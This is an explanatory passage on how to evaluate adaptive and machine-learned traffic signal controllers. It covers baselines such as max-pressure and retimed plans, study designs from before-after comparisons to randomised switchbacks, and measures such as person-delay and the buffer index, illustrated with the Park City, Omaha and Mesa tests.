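A learned controller may beat fixed timings only because it responds to traffic at all. To find out whether the learning helped, researchers can compare it with a responsive rule that nobody has to train. A common choice is max-pressure, which comes from research on radio networks. At each decision, the controller calculates a pressure for every phase and gives green to the phase with the highest. In the basic version, the weight of the movement from road l to road m is

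w(l, m) = x(l, m) − Σₖ r(m, k) x(m, k)

Here x(l, m) is the number of vehicles waiting to go from l to m, and r(m, k) is the share of drivers leaving m who turn into road k. The sum is therefore a weighted average of the queues on the road ahead. A phase's pressure is the total of w(l, m) over the movements it serves, each multiplied by the rate at which vehicles can leave on green.

Suppose 12 cars are waiting to go east and 8 to go north. The average queue on the road ahead is 10 cars for eastbound traffic and 1 for northbound. If all cars can leave at the same rate, the eastbound and northbound pressures are in the ratio of 12 − 10 to 8 − 1, or 2 to 7, so the northbound cars get the green. A rule that always served the longest queue would give the green to the eastbound cars, which would then wait behind 10 others.

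*A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces the proof that makes the max-pressure rule attractive. In a simplified model of a road network, the rule keeps every queue from growing without limit if any signal timing could. It needs no demand forecast or central computer. But the proof assumes that queues take up no space, cars reach the next queue instantly, every turn has its own queue, and the share of cars making each turn stays fixed. Real queues can block the junction behind them. Researchers have therefore mostly checked the rule in simulators, and the field tests the review lists cover only seven junctions, in India and Indonesia.

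Max-pressure's guarantee concerns how much traffic the network can handle, not how long each driver waits, so max-pressure isn't always harder to beat than fixed timing. In *LightSim* (2026), a paper on a fast traffic simulator, the average delay at a single junction was 0.67 seconds under fixed timing and 1.09 seconds under max-pressure. Two learned controllers reduced it to zero. These delays are so short that the test was easy for every controller.

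Max-pressure can itself be compared with a weak baseline. In *PointQ model of an arterial network* (2015), it cut simulated travel time along one route from 650 seconds under the existing fixed plan to 475, or 27 percent. But the simulation had added 270 vehicles per hour diverted from a freeway, which the existing plan did not allow for. The researchers also tested a retimed plan, which is the fairer baseline if the diversion is foreseeable. If the diversion comes without warning, there is no time to retime the signals, and the existing plan is a reasonable baseline.

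### Weak baselines in machine-learning papers

Untuned fixed timing is an easy baseline to set up in a simulator. Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, tested a controller that uses a learned model of traffic to plan ahead. One of the test networks had 21 quite different junctions, yet the fixed-time baseline gave every green phase 30 seconds, with no offsets between signals. An engineer would normally give a busy road more green time than a quiet one and coordinate neighbouring signals, so a win over this baseline is weak evidence of what a city would gain.

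Nguyen and colleagues' comparison with max-pressure is much more informative. Where the lanes at a stop line are short, queues extend beyond the stretch the usual measurements cover. Their controller could also count the cars stopped further back. They gave max-pressure the same extra counts, and their controller still reduced travel time by 13 percent. That figure excludes the benefit of measuring more of the queue, just as repairing the detectors before a field test would exclude the benefit of the repairs.

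Researchers can tune the conventional signal too. The reductions of 11 to 32 percent in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* were measured against an actuated signal that detected every movement, used the same minimum greens and clearance times as the learned controller, and had timings optimised separately for each demand pattern in the test. So a learned controller can still beat a strong baseline, at least in simulation.

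*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews 82 papers from another field, the use of machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems faster than standard numerical methods. Of these papers, 76 reported beating the standard method. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76, or 79 percent, had used a weak baseline.

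They had two requirements for a fair comparison. The first is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard method also runs faster if its user accepts a less accurate answer. Without this rule, one could run the same method at high and low accuracy and report the difference in running time as an improvement. The second requirement is to use an efficient standard method for the problem. Comparing a learned controller with old signal timings would fail the second requirement. Giving it better detectors than its rival would go against the purpose of the first, which is to compare methods on equal terms.

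McGreivy and Hakim then used stronger baselines to repeat the comparisons from ten papers. In seven of the ten, the standard method beat the learned one. The papers with fair baselines also tended to report smaller gains. The ten were mostly highly cited papers on simpler problems, so the seven-in-ten result may not hold for the whole field. Neither figure is an estimate for traffic signals. Three papers had the familiar fault of giving the gain over a weaker baseline in the abstract and putting a stronger baseline in the results section or an appendix, where fewer readers would see it.

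### When the incumbent really is neglected

A vendor can fairly reply that many cities still use old timings. An older US Department of Transportation brochure, *Intelligent Transportation Systems for Traffic Signal Control*, cites an estimate that as many as 75 percent of American signals could run more efficiently with new timings, coordination or updated equipment. Radin and colleagues note that limited resources restrict how often agencies retime their signals. If a city will never retime its signals, comparing the new system with a perfect timing plan understates what the city's drivers would gain.

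A better version of this reply is that a fresh plan becomes outdated, while an adaptive system keeps adjusting. Radin and colleagues describe this continuous retiming as the main reason to buy one. In the earlier example, suppose delay under the retimed plan rises gradually from 88 to 96 seconds over three years, when an engineer retimes it again. Delay under the plan then averages about 92 seconds. An adaptive system that stays at 85 saves 7 seconds, or 7.6 percent, more than twice the gain measured in the week after retiming.

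But adaptive systems can also deteriorate when detectors fail or nobody adjusts the settings. An agency without the staff to retime its signals may also lack the staff to maintain an adaptive system, as happened in Gahanna. A fair comparison over several years would give each option the maintenance it is likely to get in the city being studied.

The right baseline therefore depends on what the reader wants to know. A driver who wonders whether trips will get shorter needs a comparison with the signals as they ran before the change. An engineer who wants to know what adaptive control adds to good timings needs a comparison with the existing system after it has been retuned and given the same detectors and repairs. A council deciding how to spend its money needs a comparison with the best alternative it could afford, with prices reported alongside the percentage improvement. Researchers who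 claim that learning made the difference need to show that their controller beats a simple rule given the same measurements. The same choice arises when a learned system is compared with human professionals, who may be average or excellent, rushed or well supported.

A city can answer several of these questions in one project by working in stages. It could measure how the existing signals perform, repair the detectors and retime the plans, measure again, and only then switch on the adaptive system. The repairs and retiming cost little, and if they deliver most of the hoped-for gain, the city can still decide not to buy the adaptive system.

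## Choosing the comparison design

After choosing a baseline, an evaluator still has to estimate how traffic would have moved under it while the new system was running. The weakest designs base that estimate on data from an earlier month, and the strongest randomize when or where the new system runs. This ranking is rough, because a year of careful before-after data can be better evidence than a two-day off-on test.

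### Before and after

A simple before-after study assumes that nothing else affecting traffic changed between the two measurements. In Colorado, evaluators timed drives along several roads before and after adaptive signals went in. The U.S. Department of Transportation notes that traffic on one of the roads, US-24, dropped by 30 percent between the two rounds. With that many fewer cars, trips would probably have been faster under the old signals too.

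Travel times alone wouldn't have revealed this, so a before-after study should always report traffic volumes for both periods. Equal volumes don't prove that the periods were alike, because rain or a closed lane can slow traffic without changing the volume. INRIX's *How to Run a Defensible Before-and-After Signal Timing Study*, a guide from a traffic data company, advises agencies to compare equivalent periods. Comparing one October with the next controls for the season, but other conditions can change during the year between them.

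Agencies still judge new systems by how traffic changes after installation. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports that time spent in traffic fell by about 30 percent at one busy junction after an AI-based controller took over. The department's *Pilot Deployment of a GPS Data-Informed Traffic Signal System in Michigan* (2026) reports delay reductions of up to 30 percent in Oakland County after a new system changed the signal timings. Both figures may be right, but to judge them, a reader would want to know how delay changed over the same weeks at similar junctions that kept their old timings.

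### Adding a comparison group

A before-after study with a comparison group measures untreated roads in both periods as well, and subtracts their change from the change on the treated road. Statisticians call this difference-in-differences:

effect = (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

T₀ and T₁ are the average travel times on the treated road before and after, and C₀ and C₁ are those on the comparison road. If trips fell from 300 to 270 seconds on the treated road and from 280 to 266 on the comparison road, the effect is −30 − (−14) = −16 seconds. That is a reduction of about 5 percent, instead of the 10 percent that a simple before-after study would report.

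Comparing ratios is safer if the roads differ in length. Had the comparison road been twice as long, its trips would have fallen from 560 to 532 seconds, and subtracting that 28-second drop from the other road's 30-second drop would leave an effect of only 2 seconds. The ratios would be the same as before, and 270/300 divided by 532/560 is about 0.95, a reduction of about 5 percent.

The design assumes that, without the new system, both roads would have changed by the same amount or in the same proportion. An evaluator can check this only if she has several measurements from before the installation, because she can't tell from just one whether the gap between the roads was already growing. If it was, it would probably have kept growing even without the new system.

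Drivers who change routes can also bias the comparison. If the new signals speed up one road, some drivers will switch to it from a parallel road, and trips on the parallel road will get shorter too. If trips fall from 300 to 285 seconds on the treated road and from 300 to 295 on the parallel road, difference-in-differences gives a gain of 10 seconds, although trips on the treated road became 15 seconds shorter. A good comparison road is near enough to have the same weather and school holidays but too far away for drivers to switch from it to the treated road. In Anaheim, Moore and colleagues had a crew drive a route outside the SCOOT area for this purpose.

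A comparison road adds its own random variation. If travel times on both roads vary equally from day to day, subtracting one road's times from the other's makes the estimate more precise only if their correlation is above 0.5. Averaging several comparison roads reduces this added variation.

### Extending the trend

An interrupted time series uses months of daily or weekly measurements in place of a single "before" figure, and extends their trend past the installation date. A basic version is

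yₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − t₀)Dₜ + eₜ

Here yₜ is the delay at time t, b is the existing trend, and eₜ is random variation. Dₜ is 0 before the installation at time t₀ and 1 afterwards, so c measures the jump in delay at installation and d measures any change in the trend.

Suppose delay had been falling by 1 second a month because a new bypass was gradually drawing traffic away. The average for the year after installation would be 12 seconds lower than the average for the year before, even if the new signals did nothing. An interrupted time series analysis would attribute the fall to the existing trend, b, and estimate the signals' effect, c, as close to zero.

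The design fails if something else that affects measured delay changes at the same time as the installation. New detectors are a likely cause. If the installer replaces them on the day the system goes live, and the evaluator uses them to measure delay, the jump may come from the measurement rather than the traffic. Using Bluetooth readers or navigation data that predate the project avoids this problem. Evaluators can also check the result by fitting the same model at dates when nothing happened. If the series often jumps by as much as it did at installation, the jump at installation is weak evidence of an effect.

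### Switching off and on in Park City

An off-on test switches the new system off and measures the baseline on the same streets, a few days or weeks before or after measuring the system in use. The comparison relies on the "off" mode behaving like the existing signal control and on traffic being otherwise similar in the two periods.

Utah's transportation department installed SCATS in Park City, a resort town, in the autumn of 2005. University of Utah researchers had planned a before-after study. They set out their method and the "before" results in *Adaptive Signal Control IV* ahead of the installation, which is good practice because it makes it harder to pick a flattering measure later. Then the town added two signals to the original 12, and a three-way junction became a four-way one, so the "before" data no longer matched the network.

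The researchers therefore changed to an off-on test (Martin and Stevanovic, 2008, *Adaptive Signal Control V*). They kept SCATS off from 9 to 15 September 2007 and on from 16 to 22 September, and drove test cars along a 7.35-mile route in both weeks. With SCATS on, average travel time was 7.6 percent shorter in the weekday morning peak, 3.9 percent shorter in the evening peak and 1.9 percent shorter at midday on weekends. The differences were statistically significant in both directions in the morning, but only southbound in the evening and in neither direction at the weekend.

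Kergaye, Stevanovic and Martin (2009), in *Comparison of Before–After Versus Off–On Adaptive Traffic Control Evaluations*, used both baselines. Compared with the "off" data, SCATS clearly improved travel time and stops, and it improved stopped delay overall. The result was less distinct against the "before" data, which were two years old. The two baselines were consistent with each other 62.5 percent of the time, which the researchers consider support for using "off" data in place of "before" data.

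The 62.5 percent agreement rate is weak support, because if each comparison had only two possible outcomes, unrelated data sets would agree about half the time. It's also unclear what rate we should hope for. The network had gained two signals and the engineers had readjusted the plans to suit, so "off" data that described 2007 correctly should have differed from the 2005 data. We can't tell from the disagreements whether the "off" mode copied the old control poorly or copied it well on a changed network.

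The off-on test compared the same junctions, with the same detectors, in the same month, which is the better argument for it. Kergaye and colleagues add that it gave the results the agency's engineers anticipated, but that doesn't make the design better. Their study does show that old "before" data can change the conclusion.

### How good is the "off" mode?

An adaptive system can look good in an off-on test because nobody maintains the plans it falls back on. Once a city relies on the adaptive system, its engineers have little reason to update the old timings, so the "off" mode gets worse each year and the apparent gain grows.

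Park City's "off" mode was better than most. In that mode, SCATS ran time-of-day plans stored in its own software, which differed only slightly from the original plans. According to Martin and Stevanovic, engineers had calculated the plans with timing software and then corrected them extensively on the street, and the department had five experienced technicians to maintain them.

Even so, the plans may not have been equally good all day. SCATS used much longer cycles than the morning plan at one critical junction, and it also did best in the morning. Martin and Stevanovic conclude that the evening plans probably suited current traffic better. If so, a longer morning cycle in the old plans might have produced part of the 7.6 percent gain. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the timings. If the adaptive system uses nearly the same cycle length every morning, and it differs from the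 one in the plan, an engineer can put the new value into the plan and repeat the test.

An off-on test leaves out the effects of new detectors and anything else that stays in place when the system is off, so its result won't match that of a before-after study of the whole project.

### Omaha and the lockdown

*Evaluating ASCT Operations for Dodge Street Corridor* (Sharma, Poddar and colleagues, 2021) describes an off-on test that the pandemic cut short. After the disappointing first stage, the vendor adjusted Omaha's adaptive system, and the city started the second stage in January 2020. The city switched the system off for the first week of February and back on from 10 February. Nebraska went into lockdown in mid-March. The table gives average travel times on Dodge Street, in minutes, from Bluetooth readers.

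| Period in 2020 | Eastbound | Westbound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February–9 February, system off | 4.92 | 4.80 |
| 10 February–15 March, system on | 5.35 | 5.72 |
| 16 March–30 April, strict lockdown | 4.90 | 4.92 |
| 1 May–21 June, some relaxation | 5.14 | 5.03 |
| 22 June–9 September, few restrictions | 5.43 | 5.34 |

The 19 percent increase that the U.S. Department of Transportation reported is therefore the westbound one. The baseline was a single "off" week in February 2020, not traffic before the project began. The eastbound increase of about 9 percent was not statistically significant in the Bluetooth data.

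If the city had switched the system back on five weeks later, all the "on" data would have come from the lockdown. The same comparison would then have shown an increase of 2.5 percent westbound and no change eastbound, because light traffic would have hidden nearly all of the loss. Returning traffic could also have made a good system look like a failure if a city had installed it in April 2020 and compared its performance a year later with that of the old signals.

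Untreated roads could have helped to separate the effect of the lockdown from that of the signals, but both roads in the study, Dodge Street and 84th Street, had the adaptive system. Correcting for the lockdown would need data like those of Rilett, Tufuor and Murphy, who compared travel times on four urban arterials before and during the pandemic. Even then, the correction would be shaky, because removing cars speeds up a congested road far more than a quiet one, so two roads with different levels of congestion wouldn't have changed by the same amount.

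The February comparison also has a flaw. The "off" period ran from a Sunday to the following Sunday, so three of its eight days were weekend days, compared with 10 of the 35 days in the "on" period. If the averages include weekends, the "off" figures are a little too low. The extra weekend days can't explain the whole difference, because Sharma and colleagues also timed drives only on Tuesdays and Wednesdays, and those trips took about 11 percent longer in both directions with the system on. In the hour after 5 p.m., westbound travel times measured by Bluetooth rose from 5.1 to 8.5 minutes. The city stopped using adaptive control during the evening peak on Dodge Street.

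### How many days a test needs

Travel times vary from day to day for reasons unrelated to the signals, so a test needs enough days of each kind. If days are independent, the number required in each arm (that is, with the system on and with it off) is

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between days and δ is the true gain. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of δ (its power). If both σ and δ are 5 percent, n is 2 × 7.84, or about 16 days per arm. With the same σ, detecting a gain of 2.5 percent would take about 63 days per arm.

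Successive days usually resemble each other, because a spell of bad weather or a nearby road closure lasts longer than a day. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.5 and halves with each further day, each day in a long block adds less information than an independent day would, and the number of days required rises by a factor of (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3. A test with one long "off" block and one long "on" block would then need about 47 days of each. If only weekdays count, that would take more than four months, long enough for the season to change.

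Alternating the days largely avoids this. Consecutive days share most of the same slow changes, so these mostly cancel out when one day is "on" and the next is "off". If the "on" and "off" days are in random order, about 16 days per arm are again enough. Strict alternation could in theory need only about six, but six days are too few to estimate the day-to-day variation reliably.

Evaluators who time drives often use the number of drives, rather than the number of days, as their sample size. Martin and Stevanovic calculated that they needed 15 drives per period to measure an average to within 10 percent, using a formula that assumes the drives are independent. They made at least 44 drives with SCATS off and at least 60 with it on for each weekday peak and direction. But these came from only five weekdays in each condition, and drives on the same morning are not independent because they share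 that morning's traffic.

Northbound morning drives were 68 seconds faster under SCATS. The variation between drives gives a standard error of about 19 seconds, so the gain looks very unlikely to be chance. But if average travel time also varied from day to day by 5 percent, or about 45 seconds, comparing five days with five would add a standard error of 28 seconds. The combined standard error would then be about 34 seconds, half the size of the gain, which makes the result only borderline with so few days. If successive days resembled each other, the evidence would be weaker still.

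The Omaha drives have the same weakness, although their result went against the adaptive system. Sharma and colleagues made 35 to 41 drives in each direction for each arm of the February test, but only on the Tuesday and Wednesday of each week. For the first stage, they compared two consecutive days in June 2019. The Bluetooth data are better evidence because the "on" arm covers five weeks, but the "off" arm covers only one.

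### Switching in random order

Switching a system on and off in alternating blocks can bias the comparison if the schedule lines up with daily traffic patterns. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes equal, alternating blocks as a common design whose drawback is a highly regular pattern. With two-hour blocks, for example, a day has an even number of blocks, so a system that is on from 8 to 10 on Monday morning is on at that time every day. The "off" data will never include that part of the morning peak. Alternating whole weekdays is safer because a working week has an odd number of days, so each weekday is "on" one week and "off" the next.

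A randomised switchback removes the pattern by drawing the order at random. The evaluator can flip a coin for each block, or fix the number of "on" blocks in advance and choose those blocks at random. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) defines the design the second way, which keeps the arms the same size. A fixed schedule also prevents engineers from switching the system on when they expect it to do well.

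Randomizing the order of on and off days allows a test that doesn't require the days to be independent. If the system had no effect at all, each day's travel time would have been the same whether the system was on or off. The evaluator can therefore keep the measured times, draw a new random schedule, and calculate the apparent gain under it. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times, and the p-value is the share of schedules with an apparent gain or loss at least as large as the observed one.

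With five "on" days out of ten, there are 252 possible schedules, so a large effect can produce a small p-value. A test like the one in Park City has only two possible schedules, off then on or on then off. Even if a coin flip had decided the order of the weeks, the p-value couldn't fall below one half. The hundreds of drives don't change this, because only the order of the weeks could have been randomized.

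### Carry-over between blocks

After a switch, the old system's effects can last into the new block. For example, a queue that built up under one controller is still there when the other takes over. Switchbacks are common at ride-hailing companies, which have a similar problem when drivers are still in the places they went to under the earlier prices.

Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, assume that an effect lasts for at most m periods. They then use only the periods in which the system has been in the same mode for the last m + 1 periods:

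gain = 1/(T − m) × Σ [ Yₜ Aₜ / P(Aₜ = 1) − Yₜ Bₜ / P(Bₜ = 1) ]

Yₜ is the outcome in period t, and the sum runs from period m + 1 to the last period, T. Aₜ is 1 if the system was on throughout the last m + 1 periods and 0 otherwise, and Bₜ is the same for "off". The evaluator knows the probabilities from the schedule, and dividing by them makes up for the periods that drop out.

Flipping the coin often leaves few periods whose recent history involves only one controller, but flipping it rarely leaves few independent blocks. To minimize the worst-case error, Bojinov and colleagues recommend flipping a fair coin about once every m periods, where m is how many periods effects last, and making the first and last blocks twice as long. If effects last two hours and the test runs for 12, the evaluator flips the coin at the start of hours 1, 5, 7 and 9. In their worst-case simulation with 120 periods,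 flipping every period instead increased the mean squared error by about 26 percent.

Guessing m too low is worse than guessing it too high. In one simulation, effects lasted two periods beyond the current one and the true total effect was 3. When the researchers allowed for only one period, their estimate averaged 2. Allowing for three made the average correct but raised the variance by about 50 percent. They suggest testing the guess by running the experiment with two different values of m and checking whether the results agree.

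*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) gives a way to handle carry-over in the significance test. Before looking at the schedule, the evaluator combines adjacent blocks into longer sections. She then keeps only the sections that were entirely "on" or entirely "off", drops the first m periods of each, and reshuffles the sections instead of the blocks. This discards a lot of data. If each section has two blocks and a coin flip decided each block, about half of the sections will be mixed and have to be dropped.

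Traffic signals have an advantage here because most roads are empty at night. If the city switches controllers at 3 a.m. and treats each day as a block, no queue will carry over from one controller to the next. Some signal companies already run broadly similar tests. In Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, the company Vivacity describes A/B testing at a junction in Manchester, where a controller trained by reinforcement learning ran the lights from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. "A/B testing" can mean anything from alternating weeks to a random daily order, so reports of such results should include the switching schedule.

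### Drivers, neighbours and other projects

In a daily switchback, queues clear overnight, but drivers' habits carry over from one day to the next. If a road becomes permanently faster, drivers from other roads will discover it over weeks or months, and the added traffic will cancel some of the gain. Drivers in a daily switchback can't tell which mode to expect, so they respond to a mixture of both, and the test measures the gain before they adjust. This is useful for comparing two controllers, but it may overstate how much faster the road will be a year later.

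The direction of an effect can depend on how long a test lasts. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) estimated how the cumulative effect changed with the length of treatment in a set of past experiments, and in 68 percent of cases it changed sign. Those experiments didn't involve traffic signals, and we don't know how often signals behave this way, but a few days of data are a poor basis for predicting the effect of a permanent change. An evaluator can check for this by ending the switchback with a few longer blocks. If the gain shrinks or grows as the blocks get longer, drivers are probably adjusting.

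A controller that sends more cars through its own junctions may only move the queue to the next one. Sharma and colleagues mention in their review of earlier research that adaptive systems have fairly often made traffic worse on neighbouring corridors. To detect this, an evaluation needs to measure delay beyond the last signal the system controls. If delay there rises and falls with the random schedule for switching the system on and off, that is strong evidence of spillover, since little else would follow that schedule.

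*Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* counts simultaneous interventions, along with carry-over, as a source of bias. If the police direct traffic on the same days that the city tests its signals, the two effects get mixed up. A random schedule makes this overlap unlikely in a long test, but in a short one the evaluator should check for it.

### Randomising the sites

A city can also randomly choose which roads get the new system and leave the others as they are. The system then stays on, so the comparison includes the effects of drivers changing routes, detector failures and the maintenance the city actually provides. Random assignment also keeps regression to the mean from biasing the comparison, because the worst roads are equally likely to end up in either group.

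This design assumes that the treated roads don't affect the untreated ones. Neighbouring signals do affect each other, so the city should select whole corridors or districts instead of single junctions, with some distance between them. If traffic changes more on untreated roads close to a treated one than on those far away, the assumption has failed.

Few cities have enough corridors to compare randomly assigned groups of them. Even when the signals stay the same, travel times on different corridors change by different amounts over a year. If the standard deviation of those changes is 10 percent and the true gain is 5 percent, the formula for days gives 63 corridors in each group. Several cities could pool their corridors, as hospitals pool patients in a medical trial, provided that each city randomly assigns its own corridors to the groups.

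A city that intends to equip all its corridors can still randomise the order of installation. Because installation takes months or years, the corridors that are waiting serve as the comparison group for those that already have the system. However, the city can't choose to equip the most promising or most congested roads first.

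## Choosing what to measure

A randomised schedule protects a test against changes in traffic, but it can't make up for a poorly chosen measure. If evaluators time only cars on the main road, they learn nothing about anyone else, even from a perfect switchback. Many projects define success this narrowly from the start. In its report on an off-on test in Jacksonville, the Florida Department of Transportation describes the main goal of adaptive control as shorter travel times and fewer stops through arterial corridors, which largely leaves out people who only need to cross them.

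### What a test car misses

In 2013, FHWA reviewed earlier evaluations of adaptive signals and found that many reported only end-to-end travel times on the main road. Most evaluators made between 2 and 15 drives in each direction. They usually added a little side-street data, which covered short periods because people collected it by hand. An evaluation in Seminole County, Florida, did more than most. According to FHWA, the team timed pedestrians with a stopwatch at three junctions but measured side-street delay at only two, over a 30-minute period.

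Some evaluators collect more data at the junctions. In Champaign, Illinois, a team working for the state's Department of Transportation measured traffic volume, delay and queue length at five junctions, first under time-of-day coordination and then under an adaptive system. In a simulator, evaluators can separate the results for each group of drivers with almost no extra work. *A Hierarchical Signal Coordination and Control System* (2025), for example, gives separate travel times for inbound traffic, outbound traffic and all other movements.

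The starting point of a test drive also affects the result. Suppose a controller holds cars at the first signal for an extra 40 seconds, then releases them into a green wave that saves 30 seconds. A test car that starts just past the first signal records a 30-second gain, although drivers who pass through that signal lose 10 seconds overall. FHWA therefore advises starting upstream of the usual queue at the first signal and finishing beyond the last signal.

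### Counting people instead of cars

A bus with 40 passengers counts as one vehicle, and a pedestrian doesn't count as a vehicle at all. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) instead counts everyone who is being delayed in each second, including pedestrians and passengers, and adds up the seconds:

total person-delay = Σ nᵢ, and delay per person = total person-delay / D

Here nᵢ is the number of people being delayed in second i, and D is the number of travellers.

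The invented junction below has 1,200 cars an hour on the main road and 400 on the side street, carrying an average of 1.2 people each. The side street also has 10 buses an hour, carrying 40 people each. A new controller gives the main road more green time.

| Group | People per hour | Average delay before | Average delay after | Change in person-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main-road car occupants | 1,440 | 40 s | 36 s | −5,760 |
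| Side-street car occupants | 480 | 45 s | 52 s | +3,360 |
| Side-street bus passengers | 400 | 45 s | 52 s | +2,800 |
| Pedestrians crossing the main road | 200 | 40 s | 48 s | +1,600 |
| Everyone | 2,520 | 41.7 s | 42.5 s | +2,000 |

Main-road delay falls by 10 percent, and total vehicle delay, including delay on the side street, falls by about 3 percent. But total person-delay rises by about 2 percent, from 105,200 to 107,200 person-seconds an hour.

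Total person-delay can still hide a few very long waits. *FairSCOSCA* (2026) describes fairness as largely overlooked in traffic control and notes that several studies measure it by the standard deviation of delay. But the standard deviation also falls if everyone waits equally long. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) measures the worst treatment directly, using the 99th percentile of waiting times and the longest unbroken period during which the average wait on any approach stays above 60 seconds.

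### The Power Road test

FHWA's test on Power Road in Mesa, Arizona, shows how much a verdict can depend on the measure. Power Road passes a shopping mall and crosses a freeway. The city wanted fair access to and from the mall and a green wave along Power Road in both directions. The test compared SCATS, an adaptive system, with the city's coordinated time-of-day plans. FHWA lists 56 days with SCATS on and 45 with it off between September and December 2012, in randomised periods. For about four of the "on" days, a hardware fault left the signals running without coordination.

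Drivers with GPS timed eight overlapping routes. Besides averages, FHWA reported the buffer index, which measures how much spare time a traveller needs:

buffer index = (95th percentile travel time − average travel time) / average travel time

If a trip takes 20 minutes on average and the index is 0.4, a driver who wants to be on time for 95 percent of trips needs to allow 8 extra minutes. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for coordination and the second is for SCATS.

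| Route | Travel time | Stops per mile | Buffer index, morning | Buffer index, midday | Buffer index, evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Southern Avenue, eastbound | 1:58, 2:08 | 1.2, 1.5 | 0.4, 1.3 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 1.3 |
| 2. Southern Avenue, westbound | 1:52, 2:08 | 1.0, 1.3 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| 3. Superstition Springs Boulevard, south-eastbound | 3:53, 3:33 | 1.7, 1.7 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.4 |
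| 4. Superstition Springs Boulevard, north-westbound | 3:20, 3:26 | 1.7, 1.7 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.4 |
| 5. Southern Avenue, then Power Road southbound | 5:01, 5:12 | 1.8, 2.0 | 1.3, 1.0 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.6, 1.4 |
| 6. Power Road northbound, then Southern Avenue | 4:36, 4:38 | 1.6, 2.0 | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.5 |
| 7. Power Road, southbound | 2:48, 2:55 | 2.2, 2.1 | 0.9, 1.4 | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.1 |
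| 8. Power Road, northbound | 2:39, 2:42 | 2.0, 2.5 | 1.4, 1.0 | 0.4, 0.5 | 1.0, 0.3 |

Average trip times were longer under SCATS on seven of the eight routes, but across all eight they rose by only about 2 percent.

Reliability changed more. Both northbound routes on Power Road became more predictable in the morning and evening. On route 8, the extra time a driver should allow in the evening fell from roughly 2 minutes 40 seconds to 50 seconds, assuming the evening average was close to the overall average. Southbound trips mostly became less predictable, and the evening allowance on route 5 rose from about 3 minutes to 7. FHWA concluded that SCATS favoured one direction at the expense of the other, although the city wanted both coordinated. Some passages of its report identify southbound as the favoured direction, but the figures and FHWA's summary chapter indicate northbound.

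These reliability figures are based on few drives. The schedule had three drives per route in each period, and morning drives took place on only two Fridays. Each morning buffer index is therefore based on about three drives, so the 95th percentile it uses is essentially the slowest drive. The midday and evening figures are probably based on about a dozen drives each.

Bluetooth readers recorded far more trips, over 4,000 for each of six pairs of locations. FHWA found negligible differences in average performance overall. The report's table of Bluetooth figures is unusable because it repeats the test-car results for routes 1 to 6, but its qualitative summary rates SCATS better for northbound travel times on Power Road at midday and in the evening, and coordination better southbound, with no difference in reliability in either direction. Both kinds of data suggest that SCATS favoured northbound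 traffic, but the larger sample doesn't confirm the change in reliability.

The Bluetooth data probably missed the queue at the last junction on Power Road. They showed trips about a minute shorter than the test cars' trips, which took less than three minutes. FHWA's likely explanation is that the readers detected cars before they had cleared the junction. If so, the data would not show a change in reliability at that queue. The Bluetooth analysis also compared one block of days, 4 to 15 November, with another, 16 to 21 November, so it lost much of the benefit of the randomised schedule.

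### What the signal logs added

The signal controllers logged every change of the lights and every car on a detector, so FHWA could calculate three more measures. Percent arrivals on green is the share of vehicles that reach a signal while it is green. It needs detectors well upstream of the stop line, and the calculation adds the driving time from the detector to the signal to each detection time. The measure slightly overstates how good the timing is, because FHWA's simple version ignores cars from the side street that may already be queuing at the line.

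A longer green raises the percentage of cars that arrive on green even if coordination is no better. The platoon ratio corrects for this by dividing that percentage by the percentage of the cycle that is green. If a signal is green for half the cycle and 60 percent of cars arrive on green, the ratio is 1.2, compared with 1 for random arrivals.

Only one junction in the test, Power Road and Southern Avenue, had the necessary detectors. The share of northbound vehicles arriving there on green was 15 to 21 percentage points lower under SCATS than under coordination in the weekday hours FHWA reported between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. So the direction SCATS seemed to favour did worse on this measure for much of the day. FHWA calls coordination's advantage marginal, which seems too mild for a gap of that size. But the logs had faults, and the same table includes an impossible negative platoon ratio, so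 the exact figures are somewhat doubtful.

The green occupancy ratio is roughly the share of green time during which a vehicle is over the detector at the stop line. When the aim is fair access, FHWA offers 0.8 as a possible target for every phase. A value near 1 suggests the phase needs more green, and a low value suggests wasted green. But at the intersection of Power Road and Southern Avenue, some phases had low values because pedestrians needed the time to cross. An engineer who looked only at the ratio might cut green time that pedestrians were using.

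FHWA also measured how long a set number of vehicles took to pass a counter. Northbound on Power Road, the count reached 3,000 sooner under SCATS from every starting time, and the gap was larger later in the day, when traffic was lighter. FHWA treats this as a real gain in throughput that chance can't explain, but the evidence is weaker than that, because the number of cars that pass in light traffic depends mainly on how many people are driving. The comparison also used only the eight days of test drives, beside a mall in the weeks after Thanksgiving.

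### Large percentages of small numbers

At the quietest junction in the test, the green occupancy ratio on Sundays was at times more than 60 percent higher under SCATS. These differences occurred early in the morning and late in the evening, when each green served one or two cars. SCATS ended unneeded greens sooner, which helps the next driver, but FHWA calls the total benefit negligible and advises readers to take percentages "with a grain of salt".

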